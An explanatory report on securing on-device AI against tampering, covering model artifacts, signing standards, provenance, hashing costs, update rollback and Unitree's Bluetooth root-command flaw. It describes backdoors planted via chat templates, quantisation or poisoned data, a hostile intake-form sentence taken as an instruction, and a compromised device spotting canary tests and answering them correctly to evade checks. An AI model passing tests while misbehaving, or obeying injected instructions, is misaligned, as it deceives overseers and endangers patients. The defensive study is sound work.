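# Tampering with AI models, firmware and tool configurations on customer devices

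## What a customer device holds and who can change it

On-device AI, or edge AI, means running a trained model on hardware that the customer holds, such as a phone, a robot, a vehicle or a back-office server, instead of in the developer's data centre. Customers choose it because their data stays on site, answers arrive quickly and the device keeps working without a network. But the model is no longer in a guarded building, so staff, repair shops, resellers and thieves can get physical access to a machine that its maker may never see again. Anyone who controls the device's update channel can also access it remotely. Tampering here means any unauthorised change to the files that control how the device behaves. Most protections against it come from ordinary software security: signatures on files, records of how a vendor built them, checks at start-up, and signed reports of what a device is running.

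For example, a small company might sell clinics a box that runs a triage assistant. A nurse types in a patient's complaint, and the box suggests how urgent the case is. The box holds a compressed open-weight model, a prompt template, a tool configuration, a document index and firmware. Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights, which are the learned numbers it computes with. The box fetches an update from the company's server once a month.

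The box is invented but realistic. Many hospitals are not allowed to send patient data to outside servers, and capable open-weight models now run on modest hardware. Some Japanese hospitals already use language models on internal servers to help with documentation, according to the review *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*. Small models can also do triage if they are trained for it. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani and Ho (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on paediatric triage notes, and it outperformed GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024. In the benchmark *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026), open models with such training matched or beat strong commercial models without it.

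The closest real counterpart is a diagnostic assistant from Soroti University in Uganda, which Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aletheia*. It runs on an ordinary 8 GB laptop without a network connection. The assistant is a prototype, and its accuracy figures rest on ten test cases. But its developers documented every step from training to installation, which makes it useful for identifying the points where a file can change.

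### The files and what they control

| Part of the clinic box | What it controls | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Most of the model's knowledge and judgement | Shift urgency ratings, for all patients or only some |
| Adapter | A small set of extra learned numbers that specialises a general model for triage | Alter behaviour while the base weights stay identical |
| Tokenizer | How text breaks into the units that the model computes with | Make a drug name reach the model in an unfamiliar form |
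| Prompt template | The standing instructions and layout around every question | Add an instruction that the nurse never sees |
| Tool configuration | Which external programs or services the assistant may call, and how they start | Send a patient look-up to the wrong program |
| Retrieval settings and document index | Which guideline passages reach the model before it answers | Hide a guideline or substitute a false one |
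| Inference program | Loading the weights and running the model | Change answers on their way in or out |
| Firmware | Starting and running the hardware, beneath the operating system | Defeat checks that run above it |

The first six rows are *model artifacts*, files that determine how a deployed model behaves. The weights get most of the attention, but attackers can also use many other artifacts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists a malicious adapter, a tokenizer that splits dangerous phrases differently, and a model repository with code that runs as soon as someone loads the model.

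A language model processes a single sequence of tokens (roughly, word fragments) and has no built-in way to tell who is speaking. A small program called the prompt template, or chat template, therefore converts the conversation into the token format that the model learned in training. Any text the template adds goes into the model's input along with the nurse's question. Users generally assume that the template only does formatting, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026). *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) counts wrappers and configuration files in the same under-protected layer.

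Aletheia has two further files that such a list easily misses. One is a screening program that checks the clinician's text before the model runs and refuses requests for drug doses. Its developers put the refusal in code because code, unlike an instruction in a prompt, keeps working if the model is swapped. However, the program is stored on the same laptop as the model, so anyone who can replace the model can probably edit the program too. The other file is a local case base. When a clinician corrects an assessment and saves it, the system can show it word for word to a later user who enters matching symptoms. If someone altered a saved entry, that user would see it as a colleague's assessment.

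### From training to memory

The clinic company, like most small vendors, would start from a model that somebody else trained. Walusimbi and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3.09 billion parameters. The adapter added about 60 million more, 1.94% of the model's size, and took just under two hours to train on a rented cloud processor. Part of the training data came from two public sets of medical exam questions. So the developer of the base model, the compilers of the exam questions and the cloud host could all have affected the result before the team distributed any files.

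They then merged the adapter into the base weights and converted the result to GGUF, a single-file format for running models on ordinary computers. Finally, they quantised it, storing each number with fewer bits, which shrank the file from 6.18 GB to 1.93 GB. Each of these steps rewrites the weights. The final file therefore matches nothing that the base model's developer published, and that developer's signature can authenticate only the base weights used to make it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* notes that model developers typically release full-precision weights rather than files ready for deployment. Others therefore have to make those files, so this mismatch is normal.

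A GGUF file carries the tokenizer configuration and the chat template as metadata beside the weights. One signature over the whole file covers all three, but a reseller could repackage the file with a different template and still truthfully claim that the weights are genuine.

Aletheia's users download the finished file from a public registry over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol. An installation script then checks the file's exact byte count and its "magic bytes", a short marker that identifies the file format. These checks catch downloads interrupted by poor connections, as the developers intended. But HTTPS protects the file only during transfer, so if someone changed numbers in the registry's copy and kept its length and magic bytes the same, the laptop would still install it.

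Aletheia never goes online after installation, and its developers leave model updating as an open design question. An attacker therefore has no update channel to hijack, but the developers can't replace a bad file without visiting the laptop. The clinic box, by contrast, receives monthly updates, which deliver fixes but also maintain a channel into every clinic that an attacker could hijack. Updates also create the risk of *rollback*, in which an attacker reinstalls an old, validly signed version to bring back a known flaw.

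The last step happens each time the device starts. Firmware initializes the hardware and starts the operating system, which starts the inference program. This program copies the weights from storage into memory and reads the template, the tool configuration and the retrieval settings. The model then runs from the copy in memory, so an earlier check of the stored file does not detect later changes to that copy.

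### What each check establishes

A *hash* is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, according to *Digital Fingerprint*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The clinic box can compute a new hash of its weights and compare it with the expected one, but this helps only if an intruder could not also overwrite the expected hash.

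A *digital signature* deals with that weakness. The company makes the signature with a secret key, and the device checks it with a matching public key that cannot produce new signatures. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a valid signature establishes who signed the data and that the data has not changed, and it keeps the signer from later denying having signed it. It does not establish that the file was any good when the company signed it. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from eight national cyber security agencies, notes that hashes and signatures both compare a file with its source, so they miss any change made before publication.

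*Provenance* is a signed record of how a build system made an artifact, and from what inputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, defines it as verifiable information about where, when and how an artifact was produced. For the clinic box, a useful record would name the base model, the adapter, the conversion tool and the build server. Signatures, provenance records and component lists together form the *build-chain evidence* that links a file on the device to the process that made it.

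*Secure boot* is a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the deny list of certificates and hashes that the version on most PCs also keeps. The list lets the machine block a start-up program that its maker has since withdrawn. These checks normally end once the operating system is running, so they do not cover a prompt template on disk unless the company extends them.

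*Attestation* is a device's signed report of the software and settings it is running, which a remote party can check. In IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, the device produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a third party decides whether to trust the device. The document gives the example of a healthcare system that sends patient records only to machines known to be in a good state.

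A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor area that the rest of the device, including its operating system, should not be able to read or alter. According to *Toward Secure AI at the Edge Threats, Defenses, and Open Research Challenges* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), TEEs are most useful in edge AI for letting the vendor withhold the model, or its decryption key, until the device has shown by attestation that its software is approved. Small devices have little protected memory, so most designs run only part of the model inside the TEE and leave the other layers exposed.

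All these checks need something to compare against. Oesch and colleagues want every device to have an approved manifest that describes its model, preprocessing, runtime, accelerator configuration and allowed versions. The clinic box's manifest would also have to list the prompt template, tool configuration and document index, because the checks can't detect changes to a file that isn't in the manifest.

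### Four attackers, and two cases apart

Whether a device is secure depends on who is attacking it. Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States distinguish four attackers, roughly in order of the access they need.

An attacker with *query access* can choose inputs and observe the device's intended outputs. At the clinic, this could be anyone at the keyboard, or a patient whose words the nurse copies in. *Software control* means control of an application, a driver or the operating system, outside the protected area. Malware has it, and so does an IT contractor with the administrator password. *Device capture* means physical possession of the device, which a burglar or a second-hand dealer could have. The attacker can then read its storage, use debug connectors, measure its power draw or electromagnetic emissions, and attempt limited fault injection, which means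 disturbing the chip to cause an error the attacker can exploit. *Laboratory access* adds invasive work such as removing a chip's package and placing microscopic probes on the chip.

The ability to tamper increases most when someone goes from query access to software control. A person who can only query the model cannot directly rewrite any file, but the contractor, who has software control, can change the prompt template in a text editor within a minute and without special equipment, unless something on the device checks that file. Laboratory work matters more for extracting secrets. A secret from one captured device can still endanger the others if the company put the same secret in all of them, so Oesch and colleagues recommend that each device have distinct credentials and that no device be able to sign releases for the fleet.

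The profiles can't be ranked simply from weakest to strongest, because holding a device does not automatically give control of its TEE, and software alone can sometimes cause physical faults. Two attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, caused such faults by misusing processors' own power-management controls, and broke two widely used TEEs, Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX. These results concern specific older implementations, but they are still a reason to ask which physical attacks the makers tested when assessing any claim about a TEE. Oesch and colleagues also ask how many queries or measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices the attacker can use.

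Supply-chain compromise and theft of signing keys fall outside the four profiles. Both break the assumption, made in Oesch and colleagues' main capture scenario, that the model's owner and the release process are trustworthy. The device's defences depend on that assumption too. Secure boot, signed updates and rollback prevention accept only what the company has approved, so they don't help when an approved file is malicious. A burglar reaches only one device, while an intruder on the build server reaches every clinic through the next monthly update. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists four routes to altering a model, two of which (compromised supply-chain components and tampered build or packaging processes) run through the supplier's side.

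A stolen key and a compromised build system can leave different traces. Someone who steals only the clinic company's release key can sign a malicious file, but the file will lack a build record from the company's own build system, and a box that requires such a record would reject it. SLSA describes a comparable case in which attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious Codecov file. Provenance, a record of how a file was built, would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders compromised the build platform itself and inserted their code during each build. The remedy for that kind of attack is to harden the platform so that its records are harder for an intruder to forge. SLSA offers no direct remedy against a producer who ships malicious software on purpose.

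Oesch and colleagues see testing a model's behaviour as the main defence against a bad model that comes through the official channel. The company could regularly send each device "canary" cases with known correct answers. But a finite set of canaries can miss the one condition that triggers the bad behaviour, and a compromised device may detect the canaries and answer them correctly.

### Tampering and its neighbours

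The clinic might log each of four incidents as "an attack on the AI", even though they need quite different defences.

- Tampering: the contractor edits the prompt template so that the assistant rates chest pain as less urgent.
- Theft: the contractor copies the weights to a memory stick and sells them. The box works exactly as before, and every hash still matches.
- Poisoned training data: months before the sale, someone slips mislabelled triage notes into the training set. The company signs the resulting model in good faith, and every clinic receives a valid signature on a bad model.
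- Hostile input: a patient writes a sentence on the intake form that the model takes for an instruction, and moves up the queue. No file on the box has changed.

Signatures and attestation address the first of these, and encryption and TEEs mostly address the second. The two aims are independent, so a device can keep its weights secret and still use an altered template. Hostile inputs are less distinct from tampering than they seem. If the patient's sentence is in the document index instead of on the form, somebody has changed a stored artifact, and a signed index could reveal the change.

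Terminology varies across the field. RAND's definition of model manipulation covers an attacker who "alters, replaces, or steals" a model. Including theft makes some sense, since it often helps an attacker tamper later. Oesch and colleagues worry that an attacker who has taken the firmware and communication protocols from one device could plant subtle faults in the rest of the fleet that appear only under specific conditions. Hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen condition is called a *backdoor*. But treating theft and tampering as one problem makes it hard to see which of them a given defence addresses, and research on defences covers the two unevenly.

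### Where the research has gone

Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, searched the Scopus database for peer-reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 on attacks against AI models running on user devices and on defences. From 260 publications they kept 61 papers with experiments, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences, and sorted both groups by type of attack. (Their introduction gives a total of 71 works, which fits if it includes the ten earlier surveys they discuss.)

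| Type of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs, made to cause wrong outputs | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 4 | 27 |
| Physical, such as timing or power measurement | 2 | 3 |
| Exposure of private data | 2 | 10 |
| Integrity, which includes tampering | 2 | 3 |
| Availability, such as draining the battery | 1 | 0 |

The defence column adds up to 43, one short of the stated total, but either way well over half the defence papers protect the vendor's property. Three deal mainly with integrity, although some of the designs against theft, such as GuaranTEE and ASGARD, are also meant to address tampering.

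The two attack papers on integrity show that the neglected problem is real. DeepPayload, from 2021, added a backdoor to models already compiled and shipped inside Android apps, without retraining them or having access to the training data. It succeeded on 54 of 116 real apps. A 2023 attack changed the code that prepares images for the model but not the model itself, so a signature over the weights would not have detected it. It worked on 81.56% of 320 apps and required no knowledge of the model.

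Some of the imbalance probably comes from the search terms. The defence query of Tsiatsikas and colleagues included "obfuscation", "trusted execution" and "differential privacy", but not "signature", "secure boot" or "attestation", and the attack query did not include "tampering". The zero for adversarial inputs means that no paper in this sample addressed them for on-device models, though general methods such as adversarial training exist. Oesch and colleagues describe a division of labour that would produce the same imbalance. They write that AI security research pays little attention to the device, while the protection of firmware and keys belongs to embedded security, a separate engineering field.

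## Signed models and build records: the OpenSSF Model Signing standard

A digital signature would expose altered weights that Aletheia's checks of file length and format would miss. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that maintains security tools for open-source software, has a standard for signing models. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work and released version 1.0 of a signing library in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The file format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

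### From files to a signature

For the clinic box, signing and checking a release would take four steps.

1. The company's signing program computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration files. It can split a very large file into pieces and hash them in parallel.
2. The program writes a manifest, which is a list of each file's path and hash.
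3. The company signs the manifest. The manifest and signature go into a separate file, so the model files themselves stay as they were.
4. The box checks the signature on the manifest, hashes its own files again and compares the results with the list. If any entry differs, the check fails.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates model signing on Granite 3.2 2B Instruct, a small language model from IBM. Signature verification succeeds on a freshly signed copy but fails after the user deletes one configuration file, even though the weights have not changed.

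CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition for secure AI, points out that a signed manifest lets a device check only the files it uses, while the single signature still ties them to the same release. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but someone could then combine validly signed files from different releases, such as new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still pass. If one signature covers a single large package instead, a device that needs only one component has to process the whole package to check it, according to Red Hat.

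The clinic company could also put the tool configuration and retrieval settings in the manifest. Files that change in normal use are harder to cover. Aletheia's clinicians add cases to its local case base, and the first new case would invalidate any signature that covered the file. The company would have to sign such a file again after each approved change or protect it in some other way.

The check also depends on the program that performs it. An IT contractor with the administrator password could remove the check, or replace the company's public key with his own and sign the altered files. Secure boot can prevent this only if it covers the checking program and the key.

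### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

Traditionally, the company creates a key pair, keeps the secret key and installs the public key in every box. This is simple and needs no outside service, but anyone who copies the secret key can sign as the company until the company notices and replaces the public key in every clinic. OMS accepts bare keys like these as well as certificates, which are signed statements of who owns a key. The signing library can also use a key inside a dedicated hardware device, which makes the key harder to copy.

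Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets signers log in instead of keeping a long-lived key. An engineer or automated build job proves its identity to a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log that anyone can add to but nobody is supposed to be able to delete from. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, because the signature file includes proof that the log contains the entry.

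The log is meant to stop a rogue insider from secretly releasing a model under the company's name. It doesn't prevent the insider from signing the model, and it helps only if someone checks it. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a later version of the OpenSSF library, therefore tells signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

Short-lived certificates also limit how long a thief can use a stolen login, provided they actually expire. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

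Because anyone with an account at a supported provider can make a valid Sigstore signature, the box must check that the signature comes from a particular identity, such as the clinic company's release job. The library has no default setting for this, so whoever sets up the check has to supply the expected identity and the provider that confirmed it.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NGC was the first major model hub to do so. The Granite 4.0 models were the first that IBM signed, and IBM says the signatures cover all the versions it posts on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. IBM's instructions for checking the signatures still call signing "an experimental feature".

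Google tried a more automatic approach with Kaggle, its model hub. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload, verifies the signature and displays the result. This would expose a stranger who posts a model under Meta's name.

NVIDIA signs models just before publication, and the Kaggle prototype signs them at upload. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and a signature made at publication would cover the altered file. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

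Customers mostly have to verify models themselves. NVIDIA's customers download the model, its signature and a certificate, then run a separate tool. IBM's customers also run the check by hand. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* says that the signing tools leave enforcement to the user. It introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across groups of servers. The add-on stops a program from starting if its model fails verification, but it is an early version and acts only on programs that the operator has labelled for checking.

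None of these arrangements makes a customer's device check its model by default. The clinic company would have to build that check into the box's start-up process. A clinic that bought the box could not tell from a "Signed" badge in a catalog whether the company had done so.

### When a compressed copy fails the check

Suppose the developer of the base model signed its full-precision weights. If an intruder changes one byte of the weights file, its hash no longer matches the manifest and verification fails. But merging in the clinic company's triage adapter and quantising the result changes nearly the whole file, so verification fails then too, and the check cannot distinguish sabotage from legitimate compression.

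The clinic company therefore has to sign the compressed file itself. Under CoSAI's general rule, whoever fine-tunes, compresses or otherwise alters a model becomes a producer and must sign the new version. The box then checks the clinic company's signature, and the base developer's signature never reaches the clinic.

That does not show whether the company started from the genuine base model. To show that it did, the company would verify the base developer's signature before conversion, then sign a record linking the original hash to the new one. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and ranks it second of three maturity levels, above basic signing. The OMS format has an optional section that could eventually hold this information, but it was not yet supported when the specification came out.

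*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a detailed format for the link. The record would contain the hashes of the original and compressed weights, the compression method, and the name and hash of the conversion tool. It would also include the rounding error in each layer, since an unusually large error might mean someone altered the layer during conversion. Sharif submitted the proposal as an individual draft to the IETF, the internet standards body, and it expired on 2 October 2026 without becoming a standard.

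The error limits would probably catch crude changes. They are less convincing against an attack listed in Sharif's draft, in which a model behaves well at full precision but badly after quantisation. An attacker could prepare the original weights so that ordinary rounding triggers the bad behaviour. The errors could then all fall within the limits, and the record could be entirely accurate. To catch this, the company would have to test the quantised model as well as the original.

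### What a build record adds

CoSAI distinguishes an integrity claim, that a model has a certain hash, from a provenance claim, about how the producer made it. An ordinary OMS signature provides an integrity claim, and SLSA provenance adds the provenance claim.

Registries that distribute software packages often sign whatever a user uploads. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. SLSA provenance also records the source repository, the exact version of the source and the build process, so a clinic box that required this provenance could reject such a release or a file signed with a stolen key.

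Nesbitt contrasts these registries with Linux distributions such as Debian, which build packages from source on their own machines before signing them, so Debian's signature also shows how the package was built. Model hubs are more like the registries because they accept finished weights from elsewhere. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues likewise complain that nothing on the hubs shows that an uploaded model matches the one its developer trained.

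A build record is little help against an intruder inside the build system, as in the SolarWinds attack. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives a newer example involving LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised component in LiteLLM's build pipeline to publish a version that stole passwords and keys. The signatures on that version were valid because the legitimate build system had produced it.

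### A component list made during training

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires many device makers to keep one. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training data, the base model and the training settings. Developers usually give these details in a model card, a description of the model that they write themselves and that readers have to trust.

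*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which the training platform writes the component list instead. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface and cannot run any other code. A worker program trains the model in an isolated container and records the settings and software environment. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, puts the hashes in a signed record, and produces a signed component list that refers to that record. Anyone with the platform's public key can check both the record and the list.

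On a computer with a mid-range graphics card, making the list took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, regardless of how long training lasted. That was 2.9% of the total time for the shortest job (13.5 seconds) and under 0.2% for the longest (231 seconds). The test models were small, though, and hashing time grows with file size, so a large language model would take longer.

The restrictions are a more serious drawback. The prototype supports only classification and regression tasks in the TensorFlow machine-learning framework, and developers cannot use their own training scripts, so the clinic company could not currently use it to train its triage adapter. The list also covers only training, so the merging, conversion and quantisation that follow would need their own records.

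Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would miss poisoned data in a valid format, because it checks a dataset's structure but not whether the contents are trustworthy. The component list would contain the correct hash of the bad dataset, which could still help after an incident because the company could search its lists for every model trained on that file.

### The time it takes to check

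CoSAI recommends verifying a model as close as possible to its use, ideally just before a program loads it into memory. The box then has to hash the whole file every time it starts the model. A model with 70 billion parameters at four bits each takes up about 35 GB. At an assumed speed of 2 GB per second, hashing it takes about 17.5 seconds.

Some hash functions are much slower. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an older language model that was 8.6 GB in their tests. That is about 0.33 GB per second.

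| Model file | At 2 GB per second | At 0.33 GB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, 1.93 GB | 1.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Larger model, 35 GB | 17.5 seconds | 106 seconds |

A clinic that restarts its device once a month would hardly notice a 17.5-second delay. The delay matters more on a device that loads several models in turn or has to recover quickly after a crash, where an engineer might be tempted to turn the check off.

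Sentry moves the work to the graphics processor (GPU), which can do thousands of small calculations at once. Ordinary hashing has to go through a file in order, because each step uses the result of the previous one. Sentry instead divides the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them independently. It then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and changing any block changes the final hash.

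In the best case, Sentry hashed GPT2-XL on a graphics card 269 times faster than an ordinary processor did, using SHA-3, a hash function that is slow on ordinary processors. Many processors have special instructions for the more common SHA-256, and with that function the gain on the same card was between 1.1 and 30 times, depending on the model and the version of Sentry. If a 30-fold gain carried over to the 35 GB file, the wait would fall from 17.5 seconds to about 0.6. But Gan and Ghodsi used a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, which is probably better than a clinic box would have. The largest model they tested was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters.

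A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory, and the simplest version of Sentry first copies them into one continuous block. This doubles the memory needed, and a small device may not have enough. The "in-place" version reads the layers where they are. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL and was usually the fastest.

Besides its speed, Sentry has the advantage of preventing an attacker from swapping the model file between the check and the load, which is possible when a program reads the file separately for each. It does this by checking the copy already in GPU memory, although an attacker may still change the weights there after the check.

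To add Sentry to a box that uses OMS, the clinic company would have to sign both Sentry's hash and the OMS manifest, because Sentry hashes the weights as they lie in memory while the manifest lists hashes of files. It would still need the manifest to cover the prompt template and tool configuration. Sentry currently supports only NVIDIA GPUs. Its design also assumes that the machine doing the checking is secure, which is not true here because the contractor has the administrator password.

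### Signed does not mean safe

A valid signature does not show that a model is safe or good, since an honest company can still sign a poisoned model or a poor one. Google (2025) wrote that signing during training and checking before every use "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", assuming that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. That claim is too strong even if the assumption holds.

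CoSAI is more careful on this point, saying that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data. Yet CoSAI claims in the same paper that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. That can't be right, because a company's signature on a badly tested triage model mainly proves that the model came from that company.

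Signing works well for blocking models from untrusted publishers. In February 2024, researchers reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. The uploaders could have given every model a valid signature, but a clinic box that accepted only the clinic company's identity would still have rejected them all. The box would accept an old release signed by the company, so the update system needs separate protection against rollback.

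CoSAI describes a third kind of claim, in which someone signs a statement that a model has a certain property, such as a benchmark score. A hospital could ask an independent tester to sign the box's results on a set of triage cases. The signature would tie the score to one exact file. This matters because quantisation can reduce accuracy, so a score for the full-precision model is weak evidence of how well the compressed copy on the box performs. A good score, like a passed canary test, would not rule out a backdoor.

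### Why outsiders cannot confirm a model by rebuilding it

Users of ordinary software can avoid trusting the builder if the developer publishes the source code and arranges the build so that the same source always produces exactly the same file. An outsider can then rebuild the program and compare its hash with that of the released file. If an intruder on the build server has added something, the hashes differ.

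Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this does not work for trained models, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights. One reason is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU does many additions in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time. These tiny differences grow over millions of training steps.

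If an attacker takes over a training cluster and adds a backdoor, the model still gets a valid signature and a valid build record. An outsider who repeats the training will get a different hash, but that doesn't prove tampering, because the hash would differ for an untampered model too. Reading the file does not help much either. A person can spot a strange instruction in a prompt template, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading billions of numbers. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and similar systems only "relocate" the problem, because customers must now trust whoever signed the build record instead of trusting the file.

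The argument is strongest for very large training runs. Cesarano and Monperrus's phrase "inherently non-reproducible" is slightly overstated for small ones. Common frameworks such as PyTorch have settings that force operations to give the same result each time on the same hardware and software, though usually more slowly. A vendor that trained only a small adapter could use these settings and publish the exact set-up. An outsider would still need matching equipment and the training data, which a medical company often could not share.

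Cesarano and Monperrus consider splitting the process into parts the most practical remedy. Preparing data, converting formats and quantising can all give identical results each time, so an outsider can repeat them and compare hashes. Only training then needs other evidence. In the clinic company's case, an auditor with the base weights, the adapter and the same version of the conversion tool could reproduce the final file. The auditor could then confirm that nobody had tampered with the model during merging or compression, without having to trust the company's conversion server.

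One suggested way to check the training step itself is for an auditor to repeat the training several times and see whether the released model falls within the normal range of results. This might be practical for an adapter like Aletheia's, which took under two hours to train. But a model with a backdoor that changes the weights only slightly might also fall within that range.

The other approach is to train on hardware that can produce signed evidence of what it ran. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe AICert, an existing system that uses a computer's security chip to tie the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting weights. It supports fine-tuning in a fixed software environment, which is roughly what the clinic company has to do. They chose not to base AIBoMGen on trusted execution environments, the more common form of such hardware, partly because of cost and partly because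 researchers have repeatedly found ways to leak secrets from them.

Neither approach yet works at the scale of the largest training runs, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. The clinic company could therefore document its own two hours of training in detail and still have to trust the base model. Repeating the training would not expose poisoned data anyway, because a model retrained on the same data would probably learn the same backdoor.

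## Malicious updates to robots, vehicles and other machines in the field

A signature on a model shows who released it. A machine that updates itself must also check that the release is current and that the machine's maker meant to send it. These checks matter because robots and vehicles can injure people if a bad file changes how they move.

### How an update travels

A warehouse robot might receive its firmware and vision model in one package. The maker's build server assembles the package, a release job signs it, and the maker puts it on a download server. The robot regularly checks that server for updates. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that the update program on the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, connects to the maker's servers within five seconds of start-up.

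A typical robot then checks the package and writes the new files to a spare storage area while the old version keeps running. It restarts from the spare area and returns to the old version if the new one fails to start. In a car, a central computer usually downloads the package and passes files to many smaller control computers, some of which lack the computing power for elaborate checks. Even a package that contains no model can affect one already on the machine, since firmware can alter weights after they load into memory.

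This process can go wrong in four ways:

- Forged update: the robot installs a package that the maker never released.
- Rollback: an attacker offers last year's package, which still has the maker's genuine signature.
- Withheld update: an attacker blocks the download or keeps presenting an old version as the latest. No file on the robot changes, so every hash and signature still matches while known flaws stay open.
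- Malicious release with valid credentials: an attacker gets hold of the maker's signing key, publishing account or build server, and the robot accepts the package like any other.

A signature check stops only forged updates. The usual protection against rollback is a version counter that can only increase. The robot uses it to store the number of the newest version it has run, and rejects any package with a lower number. The counter should advance only after the new version has started properly, because otherwise the robot could not return to the old version after a failed update.

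The counter also has to cover the model. If it covers only the firmware, an attacker could reinstall an old vision model that fails to detect forklifts, and the firmware would still be up to date. If the maker has a good reason to restore an old model, such as that the machine drives worse with the new one, it has to release the old model again under a new version number.

### The Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots

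Unitree's walking robots are cheap enough for many research laboratories to buy, and Nottinghamshire Police in England have tested one. On 20 September 2025, *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025) disclosed a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take over the four-legged Go2 and B2 models and the humanoid G1 and H1.

The flaw was in the feature that connects a new robot to the owner's Wi-Fi. The owner's phone sends the network name and password over Bluetooth, encrypted with a key that Unitree had built into every robot. Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could communicate with all of them. To pass the identity check, a phone only had to send a fixed word encrypted with that key. The robot placed the network name and password in a system command without checking them, so an attacker could add commands to either field and the robot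 would run them as root, the account with unrestricted rights over the operating system.

An attacker with only a radio could thus gain full software control. Makris and Finisterre built working tools that rebooted a robot, opened it to remote login or ran any other command. They called the flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. That follows from how the flaw works, but they reported no trial in which one robot infected another. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a formal notice from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), adds that an attacker could walk a captured robot towards other robots to infect them.

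Makris and Finisterre did not report replacing firmware or an AI model. But Makris told IEEE Spectrum, in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), that an attacker could plant a hidden program in the start-up routine and stop the robot from installing new firmware without the owner noticing. This would be a withheld update carried out from inside the robot, and it would also block the fix for the original flaw. Root access would probably let an attacker change model files too, unless something outside the operating system checked them.

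### How Unitree responded

Finisterre first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. The company set up a security email address two weeks later, but on 20 July it told the researchers that fixes would need a redesign "taking quarters or years". They heard nothing after 25 July and published in September. In their summary, the researchers accuse Unitree of giving no acknowledgement, which is too harsh, since their own timeline lists several replies. But Unitree had no fix ready after four months, even though the researchers had published the shared key in July.

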